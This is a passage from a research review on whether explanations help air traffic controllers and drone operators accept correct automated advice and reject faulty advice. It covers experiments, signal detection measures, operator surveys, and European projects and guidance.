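One experiment could separate most of these possibilities. Researchers would first measure each controller's usual margin, then give that controller some advice that meets it and some that falls 3 miles short. Each kind of advice would appear in four conditions: with no text, with the CPA, with an equally long but irrelevant line such as the time of the calculation, and with a comparison between the advised turn and the controller's usual one. The simulator could not include a tool for measuring separation, because controllers could then look up the CPA in every condition.

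If the preference-gap account is right, stating the CPA will lower acceptance of the short-margin advice, while acceptance of the other advice will stay the same or rise. If the irrelevant line lowers acceptance as much as the CPA does, the content of the explanation is not the cause. If the comparison restores acceptance of the short-margin advice, controllers had been missing a reason and were not simply attached to their own margin. If it doesn't, that would suggest some preferences are too firm for an explanation to change.

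The main comparison is between how much the CPA lowers a controller's acceptance of short-margin advice and how much it lowers the same controller's acceptance of matching advice. With 34 controllers, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two. Measuring each controller's usual margin may be harder than finding the controllers. MUFASA recorded four solutions per conflict and MAHALO six, which gave only a rough idea of what each controller preferred. Westin would have liked about twenty, but a controller who meets the same conflict twenty times is likely to recognise it, even if researchers rotate the map.

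## Do explanations help operators reject bad advice?

Explanations have so far done more to help people accept good advice than to help them reject bad advice. The clearest evidence comes from Australian experiments on choosing unmanned vehicles for missions. With a fuller explanation, participants accepted more correct recommendations but rejected about the same number of wrong ones. In another experiment, people who could see the conditions of the task were better at resisting a faulty system, although other features of the design may have helped them. Westin's experiments could not test whether explanations help people reject bad advice, because every advisory in them was safe.

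### Why more acceptance can be worse

Suppose a system gives 100 advisories, 10 of them wrong. With display X, operators accept 95% of the good advice and 80% of the bad. With display Y, they accept 90% of the good and 30% of the bad.

| | Display X | Display Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good advisories accepted, out of 90 | 85.5 | 81 |
| Bad advisories accepted, out of 10 | 8 | 3 |
| All advisories accepted | 93.5 | 84 |
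| Correct decisions | 87.5 | 88 |

Operators accepted more advisories with display X than with display Y, but they accepted eight bad ones with X and three with Y. The number of correct decisions differs little between the displays because it counts every mistake equally. An operator who rejects a sound heading has to find another one, but accepting a bad heading may put two aircraft on course for a loss of separation.

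Operators using Y are more cautious, but they also reject 4.5 more good advisories. If only one advisory in 1,000 were wrong, Y would prevent one bad acceptance for every 100 extra rejections of good advice. Y would then be the better display only if accepting a bad advisory did at least 100 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That may well be true when bad advice risks a collision, but not when it leads to a slightly longer route.

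Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, call accepting incorrect advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse". Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. According to *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, the test is whether people's reliance changes with the quality of the recommendation, not how much they trust the system.

Researchers often summarise the two rates with measures from signal detection theory. If H is the share of good advice that people accept and F is the share of bad advice that they accept, then

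d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling good advice from bad. A more negative c means that they lean further towards accepting whatever they are told. Display X has a d′ of 0.80 and a c of −1.24, while Y has a d′ of 1.81 and a c of −0.38. Y's operators discriminate better and are also less inclined to agree.

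### Finding a sensor fault behind the advice

Borst and colleagues tested whether a domain display could help people notice that automated advice was based on bad data. Sixteen students and staff from Delft supervised a simulated sector with about eleven aircraft. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each advisory before the system carried it out. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its real one, which made three of the four advisories in the run wrong.

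The solution space diagram (SSD) used the same broadcast positions as the advice, so it contained the same error. Participants could detect the error by noticing that a no-go zone did not line up with its aircraft on the radar picture, which showed the true position.

All participants had the SSD, but only half had the version that highlights which aircraft belongs to which zone. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers counted a fault as diagnosed when someone identified the aircraft and explained what was wrong with its position. The group with highlighting diagnosed significantly more faults in complex traffic (p = .046), but not in simple traffic.

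Better diagnosis did not clearly lead to better decisions. The group with highlighting rejected more of the wrong advisories, but the difference was not significant, and both groups accepted many of them. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received an advisory, so ten of the sixteen used the buttons mainly to gain control. They could accept a bad advisory and then give the aircraft a different heading, which would still count as accepting it. Other participants thought the reported position was off to one side rather than behind, so they judged the advice inefficient but safe. They accepted and adjusted it, then had to intervene again because they had misunderstood the fault.

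Only three participants rejected all or nearly all of the wrong advice. Two had the highlighting and used it the way the researchers considered most efficient, first clicking on the zones near the advised heading to see which aircraft they belonged to. Most of the others with highlighting preferred to point at one aircraft after another. Nobody had taught them the more efficient method, so training might have improved the results.

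The experiment had no group without the SSD, so it shows at most that linking the diagram to the radar picture helps people find a fault, not that the diagram itself does. Borst and colleagues review studies of process plants that give some support for the wider claim. In one by Reising and Sanderson, operators diagnosed failures best with an ecological display backed by a full set of sensors. In another, by Burns, people noticed faults soonest when the display kept related data fairly separate, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it combined the data most closely.

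Borst and colleagues also warn that showing people the alternatives makes them more likely to disagree with sound advice. In the invented example, such a display could lower acceptance of the 90 good advisories as well as the 10 bad ones.

### Showing the conditions before the recommendation

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, varied how much people knew about the task before they saw a computer's recommendation. Online participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars by a proposed route. They all saw six charts of the route, including its speed and heating, and made a first decision. The computer then recommended landing or aborting, and they made a final decision.

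One group received no domain explanation. A second group first saw three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A third group saw the same screens and answered a question about each. The screens are a domain explanation because those conditions limit any landing, whoever plans it. The screens also matched the information that the computer was supposed to be using.

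Ninety people worked with a computer that was always right, and another ninety with one that was right in 60% of landings. When the unreliable computer was wrong, people who knew the conditions agreed with it significantly less often (p < .001), and average agreement fell towards 40% as their knowledge increased. When the computer was right, agreement tended to rise towards 100%. These changes partly cancelled out when all landings were combined, and the overall effect on agreement was not significant (p = .081), so a researcher who looked only at overall acceptance would have missed the benefit.

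With the reliable computer, knowing the conditions improved people's first decisions but made no significant difference to their final ones. All groups ended up agreeing with the computer about 90% of the time, because those who knew less changed their minds when they saw its recommendation. Deferring in this way did harm when the computer was wrong.

This is the best evidence that a domain explanation can help people reject bad advice, but the study's design favoured the explanation. The computer failed only in particular weather, which the first group could not see. Participants who saw the conditions also received the computer's always-correct verdict on whether they were risky. If the computer had called the conditions risky and then recommended landing, the contradiction would have revealed the bad advice. The extra screens also made people assess the situation before they considered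 the route, and there was no time limit. A controller with thirty seconds to answer might not be able to do the same.

People who saw the conditions reported more effort and mental demand. Their trust in the computer's abilities did not differ significantly, even though they followed its bad advice less often. Making participants mark each chart of the route as good, bad or uncertain had no significant effect on how often they agreed with a wrong recommendation.

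### Advice on unmanned vehicles

Most tests of agent explanations with wrong advice come from experiments in which one person directs several unmanned vehicles, using displays that generally follow the SAT model. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of vehicles on missions. Van de Merwe and colleagues, summarising this line of work, report that participants with more transparency accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. A similar study by Stowers and colleagues (2020) also found a higher share of correct responses.

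Bhaskara and colleagues reported a much less favourable result in 2021. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that greater transparency in that study made people more inclined to agree with the software. They rejected fewer incorrect recommendations and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft then ran a larger experiment with 131 students. On each mission, software recommended one of two vehicles after comparing their travel time, their fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The software also had to allow for conditions along the route, such as rain. A simple display showed how much weight each factor carried. A more detailed display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, and used bar charts to show how it had calculated the scores.

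The software was wrong on a quarter of missions because it had missed a relevant condition or misjudged its effect. The fuller display contained the evidence of the mistake. For example, if the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the bar in the chart, so participants could catch the error by comparing the two.

The table gives results for the simple and fuller displays. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues ran the two 2025 experiments, which used nearly the same task.

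| Experiment | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, no confidence ratings (64 students) | 85% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| 2024, with confidence ratings (67 students) | 87% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| 2025, first experiment (73 students) | 88% → 92% | No significant difference |
| 2025, second experiment (88 students) | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

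For every 100 recommendations in the first row, students accepted about 64 good ones with the simple display and 68 with the fuller one. They accepted about seven bad ones with either display. The fuller explanation was an improvement because it reduced disuse (rejecting good advice), but it did not change misuse (accepting bad advice).

The sample was large enough to make this result more informative than the null results on acceptance in air traffic control. Even if the students' rejection rates with the two displays were unrelated, which would make the estimate least precise, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run only from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The fuller display might have helped students reject bad advice slightly more often, but it clearly helped far less than display Y does in the invented example.

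Tatasciore and colleagues later pooled six of their group's experiments. On average, greater transparency raised d′ and acceptance of correct advice, but not rejection of incorrect advice. It also strengthened people's bias towards agreeing. They decided faster, felt less burdened and trusted the software more, so the fuller display would have looked better on most measures a designer might check.

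A likely reason is that the fuller display looked just as convincing when the software was wrong. It still outlined the recommended vehicle in green and labelled it "better". Participants would find the mistake if they compared the chart with the map, but a glance at the chart alone would show them more support for the wrong choice. NASA's pilots also checked less when their planner gave them more information.

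People may check advice more carefully when they expect mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants knew before each set of missions how reliable the software would be. Tatasciore and colleagues report that more transparency helped participants reject bad advice when reliability was low but not when it was high. This is a problem for safety-critical work, because organizations are unlikely to install software they know is unreliable.

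In the 2024 experiment, the researchers also tried to direct people's attention by having the software rate its confidence. Its advice was right 60% of the time when it was "somewhat confident" and 90% of the time when it was "highly confident". Students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations given with lower confidence, but only 64% of those given with higher confidence. They also accepted less of the correct advice when confidence was lower, 87% compared with 91%. With the ratings, students relied more on the advice that was more likely to be right, but they didn't get better overall at telling good advice from bad.

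The wider SAT evidence is uneven. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found that researchers had put different information under the same SAT level, sometimes within a single display. They also wanted experiments to include a baseline condition with no explanation, to show whether explanations help people do better.

### Nuclear plants

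*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three simulator studies of a different kind of automation. Much of the automation in a nuclear plant works on individual components, and operators may not notice what it is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that displaying this hidden activity can help operators a great deal, but they advise caution in extending the conclusion to automation that behaves more like an agent. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review also reports faster responses with component-level transparency.

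According to Skraaning and colleagues, a 2009 experiment in the same line of research showed that information about the inner workings of automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

These studies are only indirect evidence about advisories. An operator who learns that an automatic system has changed something in the plant gains a fact about the plant, while an explanation of why software recommends an action gives the operator an argument for it, which may be a bad one. This difference could explain why component-level transparency did better, though the studies did not isolate it.

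### When does an explanation repeat the error?

A constraint display and a system's rationale can each expose errors that the other repeats, unless both rely on the same faulty data. The table applies this to aircraft A and B, assuming that separate software draws the solution space diagram.

| What is wrong with the advice | What the diagram shows | What the system's rationale shows |
|---|---|---|
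| Both use a wrong position for B | The same error | The same error |
| The system miscalculates the separation from correct data | The advised heading lies in the no-go zone | A separation that looks adequate but is wrong |
| The system ignores a third aircraft | The third aircraft's no-go zone | An omission that the controller has to notice |
| Someone has set the target to 3 miles instead of 5 | The advised heading lies in the no-go zone | "Target separation: 3 miles" |
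| The system avoids an area that has reopened | Open space on a shorter route | The closed area as its reason for the detour |

A system that has a target of 3 miles and rounds up to the next 5 degrees would advise a 10-degree turn, which leaves 4.9 miles. The diagram shows that the turn is too small and the rationale shows why, so a controller with both could reject the advice and report the cause.

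The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners illustrate what can happen when operators get neither kind of explanation. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Skraaning and colleagues point out that the pilots could not see what the software was doing and that their manual did not mention it. A message such as "Nose too high: pushing it down" would have repeated the sensor's error, but it would also have shown the pilots which system they were fighting and which reading to doubt. MCAS acted on its own rather than giving advice, but an explanation of faulty advice could help operators in the same way.

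Some experiments come close to comparing the two kinds of explanation directly. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey had 180 people play a game in which they defended cities from missiles. An agent aimed on the players' behalf and chose wrongly 20% of the time, but they could take over at any time. Some players saw the missiles' paths (domain information), while others saw the order in which the agent planned to aim.

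People who saw the agent's plan spent less time in control than people who saw the paths (p = .0015). In rounds without the agent, those who saw the paths also shot more accurately. These results fit the idea that domain information helps people judge for themselves, while seeing an agent's plan makes them more likely to follow it. However, the reported figures do not separate the times the agent was wrong from the times it was right, so the people who took over more may have caught its mistakes or interfered with good decisions.

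In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the recommendation from the additional information about the options, which most experiments combine. They suspected that people given both could feel less like they were making the decision themselves and be more inclined to defer to the recommendation. Both the recommendation and the information were sometimes wrong, so the information was not an independent check.

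None of these studies directly tests whether an independent constraint display helps people reject bad advice better than a rationale from the system. A direct test would show one group the constraints and another the rationale, and include both errors that affect only the system and errors in data that both displays use. If independence is what matters, the constraint group should do better with the first type of error but not the second.

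### Over-reliance on explained advice in recent research

Research on AI advice in other fields has found the same problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes over-reliance as a consistent finding when people receive a recommendation with an explanation. One proposed remedy is to give only the explanation, so that people have to decide for themselves. In air traffic control, this would mean showing the solution space diagram without an advised heading, but controllers would then lose the time the advice was meant to save.

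*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports more mixed results. Some studies found that explanations reduce over-reliance, and others found that they do not. The studies differ widely in their tasks and explanations. In the experiment with cyberattack alerts, explanations increased over-reliance.

Greater reliance can accompany better decisions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation, but also made them depend on it more. When most advice is correct, people who depend on it more will usually be right more often, even if they catch no more of the errors.

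The frequency of errors therefore matters. Between 20% and 40% of the recommendations were wrong in the vehicle experiments and the Mars task with the unreliable computer, and three-quarters were wrong in Borst and colleagues' fault runs. An adviser approved for operational use should be wrong far less often, and controllers would have much longer to get used to correct advice. Researchers can't easily reproduce these conditions in a laboratory. If one recommendation in 500 were wrong, about two-thirds of participants would see no errors in a 200-mission session like the one in the 2024 experiment.

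## Which explanations do operators want, and when?

Operators mostly want to know what will happen if they follow the advice. They also want to know how the software produced the advice, but mainly when the software has failed or while they are learning to use it. This pattern appears in a survey, a drone traffic simulation, trials with Spanish controllers and a series of design workshops. But none of these studies tested whether operators accept more advice when they get the explanations they ask for.

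### What controllers and drone experts asked for

Zou and Borst surveyed twelve licensed air traffic controllers and twelve drone engineers and pilots. Participants imagined supervising software that reroutes drones around crewed aircraft near Rotterdam The Hague Airport, and rated 20 pieces of information from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful).

They did this for three scenarios. In the simple one, a drone carrying medical supplies has to pass near the runway while a crewed aircraft is about to land. In the failure scenario, the software cannot find a route for that drone. In the complex one, several drones on different missions need to cross. Participants first rated written descriptions of the information. They then rated pictures of the displays, but only for the simple and complex scenarios.

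Both the controllers and the drone experts rated operational information, such as the proposed route and the predicted separation, above engineering information, such as the routes the algorithm had tried and their costs (p < .01 in each group). The test results imply that at least ten of the twelve controllers and nine of the twelve drone experts did so. One controller wanted the system to explain why it had chosen a route and what the route's disadvantages were, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful." This controller still wanted an agent explanation, but not an account of the algorithm's search.

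The survey cannot show whether operators prefer domain or agent explanations, because Zou and Borst counted four domain constraints, such as the drone's remaining range, in both the 15-item operational average and the nine-item engineering average.

Suppose participants gave 3 points to the domain constraints and the purely operational items, and 1.5 to the purely engineering items. If every item counted equally, the operational average would be 3 and the engineering average, which includes the domain constraints, would be 2.2. The gap would then appear to be 0.8 points instead of 1.5. If the domain constraints rose to 3.5 in the failure scenario, the engineering average would rise to 2.4, even though participants were no more interested in the algorithm.

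Something like this may have happened. Participants rated engineering information as more useful when the system failed, but some said they would look at the limits on the drone. The statistical support for the rise is also incomplete. Controllers rated engineering information significantly higher in the failure scenario than in the complex one (p < .01), but not than in the simple one. The drone experts' ratings of the written descriptions did not differ significantly between scenarios. After seeing the pictures, however, they rated engineering information below operational information in complex traffic (p = .027). Participants explained that too much information could overwhelm them.

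In their comments, participants said they cared more about the expected outcomes of the new route than about what would have happened on the old one. They also found wind speed and direction less useful than the other constraints, and Zou and Borst suggest instead showing areas too windy for the drone to enter.

The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but with twelve people per group, a moderate difference would usually go undetected. Drone experts seemed to like seeing the probability of a loss of separation, the kind of number that led NASA's pilots to check their planner less. One controller objected that "ATC does not control considering probability", and another would simply increase the separation if it was too small.

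### What people used in the simulation

Zou later built much of this information into a working simulator. Sixteen staff and students from Delft took part, all with a background in aerospace engineering and drone operations, but none as a working controller. In each five-minute run, they supervised 8 or 16 drones, keeping them at least 1 km from crewed aircraft with as little delay as possible. The software rerouted drones without asking for approval, and participants could take over any drone. In half of the runs, the software failed to find a route for one drone.

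Eight buttons controlled the explanations, and all were off at the start of each run. Zou recorded how long participants displayed each kind of information.

| Information | When the software found routes | When it failed to find one |
|---|---|---|
| CPA on the drone's current route | Used most | Used most, but with fewer requests for details |
| CPA if the drone flew straight to its destination | Used often | Used often |
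| Waypoint details | Some people left them on, others hardly used them | The same |
| Wind | A quick look, mainly before changing a route by hand | The same |
| Grid for setting up no-fly areas | Hardly used | Hardly used |
| Drone's remaining range | Used less | Used more |
| Waypoints and routes the algorithm had tried | Hardly used | Used more |
| Step-by-step search | Hardly used | Hardly used |

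The CPA was probably so popular because it is hard to judge by eye when one aircraft is much faster than the other and wind strongly affects the slower one. Participants could also request details such as the time and distance at the CPA, and all sixteen did so more often for the drone's current route than for the direct one.

When the software failed, participants examined the routes it had tried, often to decide where to steer the drone themselves. One of the two algorithms was Informed RRT*, the random method from Zou's earlier experiment. If the branches of its search tree got past the traffic on the right but not on the left, the right was the better side to try. One participant said this display "gave me more intuition on where to look for feasible solutions". The other algorithm searched a grid, which gave fewer such clues. Ten of the sixteen participants preferred Informed RRT*, and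 workload was significantly lower with it in the complex failure scenario (p = .044). Participants used an agent explanation much as a controller uses the solution space diagram, to find their own solution.

Operators had little interest in how the search unfolded. They opened the step-by-step version in only 8 of the 128 runs, although some people in the survey had said that anything explaining a failure would be useful. The search result gave them a direction to try, but replaying the search took time they needed for the drone.

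Some participants were confused when the software failed to reroute a drone, until they noticed that a new crewed aircraft had appeared in its way. Messages in the corner of the screen had reported such events, but participants often overlooked them because they were watching the map. Zou suggests marking the changed constraint on the map itself. With a domain explanation there, participants might not have needed to look into the algorithm.

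When the software found routes, participants used the explanations about as much in the complex scenario, despite its heavier traffic, as in the simple one, which is not what the survey might suggest. They hardly looked at the algorithm's search in either scenario, so heavier traffic could not have reduced its use much.

In both studies, the software failed by finding no route, and the operator knew it had failed. An operator who receives a plausible but wrong route has no such signal that something is wrong. The studies therefore show what information people want after a failure they can see, but not whether they would ask for the same information after receiving a wrong route.

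### Controllers who wanted a short table

The European project TAPAS gave conflict advice to working controllers in a three-day simulation of two busy sectors above Madrid. In *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems*, an earlier report on their survey, Zou and Borst classify TAPAS as concentrating on expected outcomes and MAHALO as concentrating on domain constraints.

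The advice came from a machine-learning program that looked ten minutes ahead. Valle and colleagues describe two tables that accompanied the advice. One listed each conflict, with the aircraft involved, their altitudes, the time of the CPA and a severity score based on how close the aircraft would come and how fast they were converging. The other ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the conflict. Neither table showed how the program had reached its ranking.

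Controllers could hide columns, and said they would probably need only five things: the flights involved, the time to the conflict, the separation at the CPA, the best solution, and when or where the aircraft should return to its planned route. For aircraft A and B in the earlier example, the software would show their call signs, about four and a half minutes until they lose separation, zero separation at the CPA, an instruction such as "A left 20 degrees", and the point where A rejoins its route, but it would not explain why A should turn left.

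The controllers did not think they needed more information. Conflicts often left little time for reading, and most said they already knew from experience what it would have added. They preferred to see one solution by default, with others available on request. They found the extra conflict map of little use because the radar already showed the traffic, and they found the tables more useful once they were moved from a second monitor to the radar screen.

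The controllers also tended to accept solutions they disagreed with, provided these solved the conflict. This is a reason to be careful with their judgement that the information was sufficient, because a controller who will accept any workable solution does not need the comparisons required to decide whether it is the best available. When the researchers made the prototype malfunction, the controllers noticed every time and took over. Valle and colleagues had expected this of well-trained controllers, and the result does not show that the tables helped them notice.

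The project's other prototype spread flights out a day in advance, so users had more time to read its explanations. It showed how the solution had developed step by step and why the program had delayed a particular flight. Users still said they would not consult the step-by-step account in normal work, although it would probably be useful for training and for certifying the system. They wanted a summary of how the solution would affect each sector that they could trace down to individual flights.

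### When should an explanation appear?

A designer can leave an explanation on the screen, let the operator request it, have the software show it when something happens, or keep it for training and review.

| Timing | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Always visible | Information that matters in most decisions, such as the CPA | Adds clutter even when nobody needs it |
| On request | Details that matter occasionally, such as the routes the algorithm tried | An operator who suspects nothing may not ask |
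| Automatic | Changes that the operator could miss, such as a new aircraft on a drone's route | May interrupt, or may stay hidden when the software fails to recognise a problem |
| Training and review | How the algorithm searches and where it tends to fail | Doesn't help with an unfamiliar problem during work |

In Zou and Borst's survey, controllers generally preferred to get information by clicking on or pointing at an aircraft, as they do on a radar screen. Drone experts leaned towards switching on a type of information for all aircraft or letting the system show it when needed. More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see the algorithm's inner workings, while drone experts preferred to keep the option of seeing them.

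Findings about training are more consistent. The TAPAS controllers appreciated explanations while learning how the system worked, but hardly looked at them once they understood it. According to Zou and Borst, the ARTIMATION controllers, who preferred the plain solution, thought explanations would help most in initial training and should stay hidden but available afterwards. Training has to cover more than the algorithm's normal behaviour, but a controller who learned two years ago that the grid can be too coarse may not think of it during a failure. The display therefore still needs to make that information easy to find.

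The European project CODA combines automatic explanations with explanations on request. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant that can take over routine tasks such as transponder code changes. The controller still detects and resolves conflicts, so the assistant's explanations concern who does a task rather than how to separate aircraft.

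CODA has three modes. In Manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light mode, it offers to take over a task and waits for approval, which resembles management by consent. In Proactive-Strong mode, it takes over the task unless the controller vetoes this in time, which resembles management by exception.

CODA chooses a mode by rating traffic, the number of pending tasks and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future. For each of these it calculates

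S = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

where X_c is the current rating, X_p is the predicted rating, and the weights w_c and w_p add up to 1. If traffic is medium now, will soon be high, and both weights are 0.5, the score is 2.5. CODA changes mode when the highest of the three scores stays above a threshold for long enough, which prevents it from switching back and forth. It cannot enter Proactive-Strong mode without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, which comes from physiological and behavioural measurements.

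When the assistant offers to take a task or changes mode, a brief message appears automatically. It states what has changed, which flight or task is affected, why now, what will happen if the controller does nothing, and what the controller can do. The reason can be as short as "predicted traffic high", with more detail in a separate panel on request. The software can take this reason directly from the score that crossed the threshold, so the explanation can be faithful.

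The design grew out of three workshops with eight experienced controllers who also worked as instructors, along with three student controllers and two engineering students. The participants wanted to see what the assistant was doing, but they did not ask for longer or more frequent explanations. One commented, "You don't want to lose time by checking." They asked for a symbol next to anything CODA had changed and a preview of mode changes about five minutes ahead. For information about their own mental state, a one-word fatigue alert was enough, with details available on request.

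They also said that five seconds was much too short a limit for vetoing the assistant, and suggested ten or fifteen. The Shannon controllers needed more than five seconds on average to reject an advisory, even without an explanation to read. If the software acts when a five-second limit runs out, an operator who spends four seconds reading an explanation has one second left to veto.

These are design requirements from a small group of experts. Veyrié and colleagues did not measure whether the messages improved understanding, workload or trust. The participants' preferences also may not apply to conflict advice, where a mistake is more serious and a controller may have better reason to check the advice.

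### What European guidance asks for

In 2024, EASA, the European aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on AI. Veyrié and colleagues report that it emphasises giving end users understandable, timely information about how an AI system behaves. It also covers trust, human oversight and the division of tasks between people and software.

The paper classifies systems that cooperate or collaborate with people under human oversight as Level 2. The more advanced of these, Level 2B, can change their strategy and the division of tasks in real time while communicating with the human and maintaining a shared picture of the situation. Veyrié and colleagues consider CODA less advanced than a mature Level 2B system. If a system can take a task from the controller, its explanations have to make clear who is now responsible for the task, as well as why the software acted.

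EASA calls explanations aimed at end users "operational explainability". Zou and Borst drew on an earlier EASA document, the 2023 AI roadmap, to distinguish operational from engineering transparency. Their survey broadly supports the distinction, because participants who had never heard the two terms still valued the two kinds of information differently. But after a failure, the people supervising drones used information about the algorithm's search, which Zou and Borst class as engineering. Reserving all such information for developers would have deprived operators of something they found useful.

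An explanation can also be understandable and timely without being useful. A controller could read and understand "best left turn cost 14, this right turn 11" in two seconds and still not know whether the aircraft would pass 5 miles apart or 8.

### Why preference, use and acceptance can diverge

Zou and Borst's survey participants had to imagine what they would need, because they were rating displays they had never used, for a job that does not yet exist. After only seeing pictures of the displays, controllers thought the information less useful in simple traffic and more useful in complex traffic than they had expected. People who have worked with a system also know which information they can do without. In the simulation, the grid for no-fly areas never changed, so participants may have learned it in training and had no reason to display it again.

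Time on screen can also be a misleading measure of how much a display mattered. Participants looked at the wind for a few seconds and switched it off because the arrows cluttered the map, but what they saw may have determined where they sent a drone. Some left the waypoints on for whole runs but rarely opened the details, apparently because the green dots made the route easier to see. The wind display could have mattered more than the waypoints despite being on screen for far less time.

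Acceptance also depends on factors such as the quality of the advice, the time available and what the operator would have done without the advice. Most survey respondents expected explanations to have a considerable influence on whether they accepted and trusted the system, but the experiments that measured responses to advice found no significant overall effect on acceptance. These findings can both be true if respondents were thinking about whether they would agree to work with such a system at all, rather than whether they would accept a particular heading. One respondent, a controller, said explanations would make no difference to acceptance because the main concern was the number of aircraft in flight.

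An operator may also want an explanation to find a reason to reject the advice. This makes explanations on request especially hard to evaluate. Suppose controllers receive 100 advisories, 80 of which look normal and 20 of which surprise them. Without explanations, they accept 76 of the normal advisories and 8 of the surprising ones. When explanations are available, the controllers open them only for the surprising advisories and accept 10 of those, while still accepting 76 of the normal ones. The explanations raise total acceptance from 84 to 86. But a researcher who looked only at the results with explanations available would see that controllers accepted 50% of the advisories whose explanation they opened and 95% of the others, and might conclude that explanations reduce acceptance.

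To avoid this mistake, researchers can randomly choose which advisories offer an explanation, then compare all of those with all the rest, whether or not anyone opened the explanation. In the example, that comparison would be 86% against 84%, a difference far too small for any of the air traffic experiments to detect.
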